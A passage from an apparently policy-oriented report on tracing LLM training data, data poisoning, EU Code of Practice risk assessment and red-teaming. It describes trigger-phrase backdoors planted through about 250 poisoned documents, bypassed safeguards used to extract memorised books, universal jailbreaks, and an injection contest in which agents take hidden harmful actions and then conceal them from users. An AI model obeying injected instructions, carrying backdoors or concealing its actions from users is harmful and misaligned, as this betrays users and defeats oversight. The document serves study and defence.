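This objection seems decisive against treating a membership score alone as proof, but it matters less if an authority only uses the score to decide which records to request. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, so Maini and colleagues assume a trusted arbiter with access to them. If the test finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, as *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out, and does not clear the developer.

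### Planted marker texts

A publisher can avoid the comparison problem by hiding a random code in its pages before publishing them. Suppose the newspaper draws one code at random from a list of 1,000, hides it in its web pages, and later measures a model's loss on all 1,000 codes. If the developer did not use the pages, the published code is no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so it has at most a 1% chance of ranking among the ten codes with the lowest loss. In general, if there are N possible codes and a rank in the top k counts as a detection, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses the same principle, comparing the planted mark with other random marks.

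This bound holds however the developer trained the model, as long as the code does not influence anything else on the web. Getting a model to memorise the marker is difficult. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into books and had a partner team train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Passages of 100 tokens were detectable when repeated 1,000 times in a book, with an AUC of 0.75, but not when repeated 100 times. Few newspapers would accept 1,000 copies of a nonsense paragraph, even hidden ones, and a provider's deduplication or text extraction may remove them.

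*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) proposes STAMP, a method that spreads the marker through normal text. A language model writes several versions of each document, using a different secret key for each to slightly shift the choice of words. The publisher puts one version online and keeps the others private. A paired statistical test will then detect whether a suspect model consistently predicts the public versions better than the private ones.

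Rastogi and colleagues tested this marking method on four sets of exam-style questions, each making up less than 0.001% of the data on which they further trained a one-billion-parameter model. They detected all four sets, and the probability of a chance result ranged from about 7 in a million to 7 in 10,000. The test produced no false alarms on models that had not been trained on the sets. For a newspaper, the main drawback is that a machine must rewrite every article before publication. Marking also does not help trace archived articles that crawlers have already copied.

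Some detection methods need only a model's ordinary answers, not its token probabilities. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proves a limit on false positives in this setting, but it demonstrates detection on fine-tuning data, and each document affects a model much more in fine-tuning than in pre-training.

### Extracting memorised text

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, no elaborate comparison is needed to show that it was trained on that passage. Researchers distinguish memorisation, where the weights contain the passage in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to output it. In the standard test, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training text and count a success if it produces the next 50 exactly.

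The length of a match matters because short matches happen by chance. If a model not trained on the passage guessed each token correctly half the time, it would get seven tokens in a row (roughly five words) once in 128 attempts, and 50 in a row about once in 10^15. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (A. Feder Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the accepted minimum.

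Cooper criticised a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned commercial models. The paper counted matches as short as five words and pooled them over perhaps 30,000 outputs per book, which together contained about 100 times as much text as the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine, but argues that the 85–90% figure is not valid evidence. He published the criticism because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the paper.

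Stricter measurements still show that models have memorised large parts of some books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only long, nearly exact passages. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models, but not those of the other two. The settings differed, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies. The researchers recovered no more than 10% of most of the eleven copyrighted books in the study.

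A model has many chances to memorise a famous novel, because the web contains many copies of it and quotations from it, but it usually has far fewer chances to memorise an article in a regional newspaper. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts with the strongest membership scores for one of their models, 713 of which were training texts. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Failure to extract a text is therefore very weak evidence that the developer did not use it.

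Successful extraction proves that the words were in the training data, but not which copy the developer used. The newspaper's memorised article could have come from its own site, an old snapshot or the forum. Under the Munich court's reasoning in the GEMA case, the source might not matter, because the copy in the weights would infringe anyway, but it would matter in a dispute over whether a crawler had ignored the newspaper's robots.txt file.

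### Matching output to an open corpus

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it directly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace for the OLMo models to search trillions of training tokens for passages that appear in a model's answer. The tool uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Because the index is sorted, each look-up halves the range left to search, so finding a phrase among four trillion tokens takes about 42 steps. OLMoTrace finds the longest exact matches, retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents by relevance to the answer.

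Exact matching shows with certainty whether a phrase is in the corpus, which no statistical test can do. It does not show that the model produced the phrase because of a particular document, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of others. Exact matching also fails when wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, an exact-matching tool, on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on seven-token fragments but fell well behind a rival method on fragments longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share.

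The largest commercial developers do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot search them. A provider could still search its own corpus internally to answer a publisher's question about a particular article.

### Proving that a model came from declared data

An auditor who receives a list of training data needs a way to check that it is complete. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that developers hand over a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the result closely matches the later copy. If the developer used other data in that interval, the weights should differ.

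Repeating every interval would take as much compute as the original training, so the auditor has to take samples. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 intervals and used undeclared data in ten of them. An auditor who repeated 100 at random, using a tenth of the original compute, would miss all ten about 35% of the time. The developer could also start from weights that it had already trained on private data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) therefore also requires a check of the starting weights.

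The auditor in this scheme sees the data and the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could make this disclosure unnecessary. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a method in which the developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its dataset, which prevent it from changing the data later, and then proves that training on those data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the dataset contains a certain article, and get an answer with a proof that it is correct.

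None of these methods is routine yet. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are still formalising and prototyping such proofs for training and working out which steps need the most resources. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that the transcript method does not apply when the data are not fully known in advance. This is the case in reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, because the model generates much of its own training material. Proving that a developer did not use a particular work also remains an open problem.

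Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the weights came from a particular dataset. A pirated novel can be hashed like any other file, so an auditor would still need provenance records to find out where the data came from and on what terms it was obtained. For now, the realistic option is probably for a regulator to inspect those records and repeat a few stages of training under confidentiality.

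### Poisoned data

Provenance also matters for security, because outsiders can write text that ends up in a company's training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

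Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In each run they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

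The team chose gibberish output partly because it is easy to measure during pre-training, though it does little harm. When they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor only slowly. The experiments used far fewer than 20 trillion tokens, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models.

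An attacker's documents must also survive crawling and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much planted text does so, and concludes that public comment sections and similar discussion pages are a feasible route for an attack. Strangers can write much of the text on a trustworthy owner's site, so recording only the domain is not enough to judge the risk.

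Under the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, signatories must check the training data of models with systemic risk for signs of tampering. The Code lists this among its measures against insider threats and does not prescribe a method. Hashes work well for this because they show whether an employee or intruder has altered a file since the provider collected it. They cannot detect text that was poisoned on the web before the provider collected it, because its hash will still match.

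Filters that look for unusual proportions are unlikely to detect 250 poisoned documents among billions, and ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A good provenance record helps mainly after someone has discovered an attack. The provider can then find every document from the same source as the poisoned ones, including copies and synthetic rewrites, and identify which models it trained on them. It must still repair or retrain those models, because deleting the documents does not change the weights.

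## Assessing serious risks before a model is released

A model trained on lawful, well-documented data can still help someone attack a power grid, so Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate such risks. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice describes a method for doing this, but each provider sets its own limits.

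### Four steps and four compulsory risks

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must:

1. identify the systemic risks the model could pose and write scenarios of how each might lead to harm;
2. analyse each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence, and estimate the probability and severity of harm;
3. decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable;
4. if not, add safeguards or tighten security and start again from step 1.

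The signatory must repeat this process whenever something substantially undermines its reasons for releasing the model, such as a serious incident or new tools that let the model do more. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, for example after a certain amount of training.

Every signatory must examine four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk: the model makes it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
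- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them or improves itself.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

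The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health, privacy or democratic processes. It has more freedom with these because it decides whether they are systemic for its model.

### Tiers, estimates and the safety margin

For each of the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers. The signatory therefore has to decide in advance what a more dangerous model would look like and which safeguards that model would need.

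The Code allows providers to express estimates of probability and severity in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in numbers. Suppose a provider estimates a 1% to 5% chance each year that criminals will use its model in an attack causing €1 billion to €10 billion of damage. The expected loss is then between €10 million and €500 million a year. If the provider's limit is €100 million a year, a middle estimate of 3% and €3 billion gives €90 million, which is within the limit, but the upper estimate is five times the limit.

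The signatory must apply a safety margin that covers the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that tests understated its abilities, or that people get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so one provider might judge the model by the middle estimate plus a little extra, and another by the upper estimate.

If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It can withhold the model, restrict its use, withdraw it from the market or add safeguards, and must then assess the model again. The rule also covers development and internal use, so a provider may have to stop well before release.

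### The Framework and the Model Report

A signatory describes its general method in a Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its models with systemic risk. The Framework includes the risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and a forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of the signatory's models has reached. In a separate Model Report, the signatory applies the method to one model and explains why that model's risks are acceptable.

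The table shows the deadlines for a first model released on 3 September 2026.

| Duty | Deadline in the Code | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the Framework | Two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model | 20 August 2026 |
| Give the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after approval | 27 August 2026 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 3 September 2026 |
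| Update the Model Report, for the provider's most capable models | Every six months | 3 March 2027 |
| Review the Framework | Every 12 months | 3 September 2027 |

A serious incident or a major change in the model can bring the last two dates forward. A provider that deliberately changes the model must finish any new assessment the change requires before releasing the changed version. It can skip a six-monthly update if nothing about the model has changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month. In the 12-month review, the provider checks whether it has followed its Framework and whether the Framework still suits the models it expects over the next year.

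The AI Office does not approve models before release. It may receive the full evidence only on the day a model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later (24 September in this example) if it considers that the provider is acting in good faith. A provider that takes this extra time must immediately send an interim report giving its reasons for proceeding.

### GPT-6 Astra and cyber offence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its risk tiers appear in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May. The document is the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code and the safety framework that California requires from frontier developers. It defines cyber offence almost exactly as the Code does, and its general definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

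| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Give small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

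OpenAI also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which uses the levels High and Critical. Its definition of Critical cyber capability before the launch matches Tier 3 almost word for word. In August, while testing was still under way, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. According to its governance framework, OpenAI applies a safety margin to its tiers by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, and it has done so even without direct evidence.

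OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Because a model may have seen a public benchmark during training, OpenAI also built a private test from recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system's core and wrote working attacks for them.

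OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on release day that Astra met the Critical threshold and stated that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Reaching this top level did not prevent the release because OpenAI bases its decision on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it gives no figure for those levels, so outsiders have no limit against which to judge the release. The framework also describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment", so outsiders can see only roughly which tier Astra reached.

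If Astra is in Tier 3, it has reached the highest cyber tier in the May framework, but the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI would therefore need a fourth tier, which would be hard to define in measurable terms because the third already covers autonomous attacks on many well-defended critical systems.

### What outsiders can see

The AI Office receives the full Framework, and the full Model Report except for anything a national security law requires the provider to remove. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

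| Part of the Model Report | What the AI Office receives | Minimum in a public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results and methods, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation | High-level description |
| Safeguards | All measures and their limitations | High-level description |
| Reasons for release | Detailed justification, safety margins, and conditions under which the reasoning would fail | Nothing specified |
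| Future development | Outline of plans for the next six months | Nothing specified |

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, criticised these limits in July 2025 for sharply reducing public scrutiny. Some companies publish more than the minimum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages, and its subjects include attempts to bypass safeguards, the model's use inside the company, and evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. According to InfoQ, it also reports that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, has become substantially harder to monitor. The Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of what providers should tell the AI Office, and in this case the public learned of it too.

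However, OpenAI's governance framework contains no forecast of when a model will reach a higher tier. The Code requires one in the full Framework, and METR (2025), an AI evaluation non-profit, includes a section for it in a sample Framework based mainly on the Code. OpenAI may have given its forecasts to the AI Office and left them out of the public version.

This explanation works less well for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has no table of tiers for that risk and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates probability and severity for the other three compulsory risks but not for this one, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. OpenAI has a point, because the success of an influence campaign depends heavily on accounts and audiences that a laboratory test can't reproduce. But the Code lets signatories replace tiers with other criteria only for risks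 outside the compulsory four, so OpenAI's approach seems not to meet the Code's requirements.

OpenAI also commits to slightly less than the Code calls for on six-monthly updates. It will skip an update if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed", whereas under the Code, changes to the model's tendencies, or to the tools and access available to it, also count.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

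The Code reduces a provider's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, since repeating every test on a smaller, weaker version of an existing model would achieve little. The provider does not have to arrange outside evaluations of that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies.

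A provider can use the exemption only if it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The two models must also have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and the provider must know enough about it to make the comparison.

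A provider could extend the exemption across several models, because the Code does not clearly prevent it from using one exempt model as the reference for the next. If eight successive models each gained one percentage point on a benchmark, and the provider dismissed each gain as minor, the last would score eight points above the original reference. The AI Office could prevent this by asking providers to compare each new model with the last one that had a full outside evaluation.

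Benchmarks that models have already mastered create another loophole. If Astra were the reference model, a later model could be much better at hacking and still not beat Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The provider would still have to consider other benchmarks and known differences between the models, but it makes that judgement itself, and the exemption frees it from using the outside evaluators most likely to challenge that judgement. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the missing assessments.

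### The signatory taskforce

According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on the real-world use of models can improve risk assessments, CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports. Participants also discussed what providers should disclose about their web crawlers.

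The most contentious topic was probably marginal-risk clauses, which let a provider change its safety approach when competitors release increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. OpenAI included such a clause in its 2025 Preparedness Framework update. The argument for these clauses is that one more dangerous model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. But if each company can point to another's release, standards could fall across the industry without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office insisted that such changes require exceptional circumstances and appropriate safeguards. The Code contains no marginal-risk clause, but signatories write their own acceptance criteria and can include one.

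The Code also lets signatories base their forecasts of higher tiers on surveys and estimates produced with other providers. Joint forecasts would reveal less about any one company's plans and give the AI Office a common timetable for preparing. The taskforce is an obvious place to produce them, although CADE did not list them among the topics of the July meeting.

### Providers judge themselves against their own limits

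The main weakness of the process is that each provider defines its own risk tiers, decides how much risk to accept and then judges its own model. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to find the model's risks acceptable.

The independent experts who led the drafting did not defend this choice directly when the Code appeared. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, refers only to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The Code's recitals come closer to giving a reason, describing the search for the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and encouraging providers to develop better ones. The Act also sets no limit on risk for the drafters to spell out. The drafters expected only 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, and the AI Office can reasonably read and question 15 different Frameworks.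 Reviewing them would be much harder if hundreds of models passed the compute threshold within a few years, as estimates cited in the experts' statement suggest.

CSET says that making providers set their criteria in advance offers some protection, because they then can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. But a signatory can revise its Framework at any time if it records how and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A provider could therefore raise its limit shortly before a release, though it would have to report the change to the AI Office, which could ask why it now accepts a risk it used to reject.

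The Code nevertheless asks for more than companies were doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with leading companies' voluntary commitments and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. But a relevant passage can be vague, and CSET cites assessments from the same period which found that almost no companies had defined acceptable risk. OpenAI's 2026 framework improves on this by defining tiers for three of the four compulsory risks, but it still does not define how much residual risk is acceptable.

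Separating responsibilities inside the company may help a little, although the executive who monitors risk management and the product team still work for the same company. A signatory can satisfy the Code by giving one executive this job, provided that person does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist for dividing such roles.

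Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind a safety claim, such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing. Providers could still decide as they liked but would have to show their choices in a comparable form. She argues that nobody currently compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This understates what the Code requires, because signatories must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and keep track of other key decisions for the AI Office. But they do not have to use a common format or make these explanations public, so her proposal would still add something.

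A stricter alternative is for the regulator to set the limit, as in aviation. The EU's aviation safety agency expects makers of large aircraft to show that a catastrophic system failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such figures with decades of data on parts and accidents. Nobody has comparable data on cyberattacks carried out with AI, so a numerical limit would depend on estimates as uncertain as the €10 million to €500 million range in the earlier example.

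Common tiers for the four compulsory risks would be more practical. Every provider would measure its models on the same scale but still choose its own safeguards, and the AI Office could see immediately if one company accepted a level of risk at which another refused to release a model. The AI Office could recommend these tiers in the guidance that the drafters urged it to issue as the technology develops. But it would have to revise them often, because Astra reached the top of OpenAI's cyber scale just over three months after the company published it.

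## Red-team testing and other model evaluations

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest cyber tier based on tests. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to run such tests and document their adversarial testing. *Recital 114* adds that providers should have their own staff or independent testers evaluate a model, particularly before first placing it on the market.

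Signatories of the Code accept more detailed standards. Under the European Commission's safety and security chapter, a test must have internal validity, meaning that the score reflects the ability being tested and not, for example, a software bug. It must also have external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the laboratory, and another team must be able to reproduce the result. Alongside fixed tests, signatories must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

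The most demanding standard concerns elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. If the scenario involves a professional hacking group that would write its own software around the model, testers must do more than type questions into a chat window. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products.

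The testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests people who have a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, have designed a widely used test, or have worked in the field for three years. The team needs enough computing power, engineers who can spot bugs that lower a score, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

The Code is much less specific about how much testing to do. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and methods, but sets no minimum number of attempts and no pass mark. When the Code appeared in July 2025, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

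### Three kinds of test

A tester may want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold.

| Subject of the test | Typical method | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do at its best | Hard tasks with tools, or trials of whether the model helps people | One with few or no safeguards |
| Tendency: how the model behaves when nobody asks it for harm | Simulated work in which the model could deceive people or exceed its permissions | The one meant for release |
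| Safeguards: whether people can get forbidden help | Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the safeguards fail | The one meant for release, with all its filters |

Confusing these tests gives misleading results. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses may score badly on a virology test even if it could answer every question. OpenAI allows for this by counting refusals as successes when it estimates an upper limit on a model's biological ability.

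How much each test matters also depends on the results of the others. If a model without safeguards can't help with an attack, it matters little whether someone can get around its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two far more capable models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. The case for releasing models this capable depends heavily on their safeguards, and therefore on how well OpenAI tested those safeguards.

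### A red-team exercise, step by step

Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example wants to know whether criminals could use it against hospitals. The team starts with a threat scenario in which a small group with some programming skill, a few thousand euros and an ordinary customer account wants help breaking into hospital networks. It then writes 40 requests covering the stages of such an attack. Before running the test, the team also writes down what a dangerous answer to each request would contain, so that no one can relax the standard after seeing the results.

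The team then gives the tasks to a version of the model that does not refuse requests. This version completes many of the tasks on a copy of a hospital network. The copy should have no connection to real systems, although companies have made mistakes in isolating test networks. Since the model can clearly help with the tasks, the team then tests the version meant for release, with its filters switched on.

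Three people attack this version: a network security specialist, someone experienced in defeating safeguards, and an engineer who writes programs to automate their ideas. They try publicly known methods, then develop their own, and record every prompt, setting and result, including failures. They use only ten of the 40 requests while developing an attack. After six hours they have a method that seems to work. They run it ten times on each of the remaining 30 requests, and it succeeds in 210 of 300 attempts, or 70%. Because they didn't use those 30 requests to develop the attack, the result shows that it works in general and not just on the examples they adjusted it to fit.

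Grading should assess whether answers are useful as well as count refusals, because a model may comply and still give useless advice. A program can check whether code runs, and another model can compare long answers with the written criteria. Specialists should then read a sample, because an automatic grader can overstate the danger by passing useless answers or understate it by failing useful ones.

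The developer's engineers now change the filters and train the model to refuse this kind of prompt. The testers repeat the same 300 attempts, and all of them fail. They also try variations on the attack and send harmless questions from hospital IT staff to check that the model still answers them. Developers routinely make such adjustments. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models resisted attacks less well than before, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz says this partly solved the problem. If the repairs and the second round of testing have to fit into 20 business days, the testers may have little time left to look for new methods.

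Finally, the European Commission's Code requires the developer to explain in its Model Report how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model. The developer must also include five random samples with each evaluation, but these are a weak check on rare failures. If 1% of attempts had succeeded, five samples would include a success only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and even without a request the developer must provide any record that materially affects the understanding of the risk.

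### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that one result tells us nothing about the next. The probability that all n attempts fail is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives about 1%, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with 300 failures. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

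An attack that succeeds 1% of the time will probably work at least once if the attacker can try it 100 times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 63% for 100 attempts at 1%.

| Attempts | Upper bound on the success rate if all fail | Chance of at least one success at a true rate of 1% | The same at 0.1% |
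|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% | 95% |

These figures are probably too reassuring, because attempts in a real test are rarely independent. The 300 failures in the hospital exercise all came from one method that the engineers had just blocked, so they provide almost no evidence about other methods. If the testers had instead tried ten unrelated methods 30 times each, and every attempt had failed, they would still not have 300 independent results. Assuming each method either always works or never works, they would have ten, and the share of working methods could be as high as 26%.

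Real attackers also learn from each refusal which wording to change, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt. They share methods that work, and the next person starts with a success rate far above 1%. Testers should therefore report how much skilled effort it took to find a working attack, as well as how often random attempts succeeded.

### Human experts, automated attackers and competitions

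The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, measures how many hours its experts need to find universal jailbreaks, attacks that get around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, compares them in *State of Jailbreaks* to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, as opposed to a single offensive remark. The table gives expert times from the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.

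| What the Institute compared | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Biological misuse and other misuse of one model | 10 minutes (other misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The Institute tested the models released six months apart for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. It broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a complex new one for the newer model. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to do the same. The new attack still worked on 89% of requests, compared with 98% for the old one, and the Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Better safeguards have so far only delayed attackers, and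 mostly in the subjects and products where companies chose to invest.

Experts are good at finding attacks that require understanding both the subject and the defences, and they can judge whether an answer is dangerous. But they are few and they get tired. Programs can send thousands of prompts and repeat them all after every change to the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the Institute's red team using a custom algorithm in this way after a chatbot refused a request for help with a lethal substance. The chatbot eventually gave full instructions. The team also got hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, which took about six hours.

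In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and extended its safeguards to cover them. To test a model's tendencies, another model can play the user, simulate the results of the tested model's actions, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. The weakness of all these methods is the automatic grader, because a search for high scores will also find answers that only look harmful.

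Public competitions bring in people a company would not have thought to hire. The largest one with detailed published results in 2026 tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week contest, which had $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid instructions in material an agent would read while working, such as an email or a file. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave the user a final answer that concealed it. Programs checked the action, and a model graded the answer.

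The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless the tester defines an attempt. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 main scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against that model, or about 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been independent and evenly spread across scenarios, the earlier formula would give an upper bound of roughly 0.9% on the success rate in each of those 24 scenarios.

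The attempts were clearly not independent. Successes against several models began to rise more steeply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker starting from nothing with a 0.5% success rate needs 200 attempts on average, while one who has copied a working attack needs about two.

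Some participants were also much more skilled than others. One produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that hires a dozen red-teamers could easily end up without anyone that skilled.

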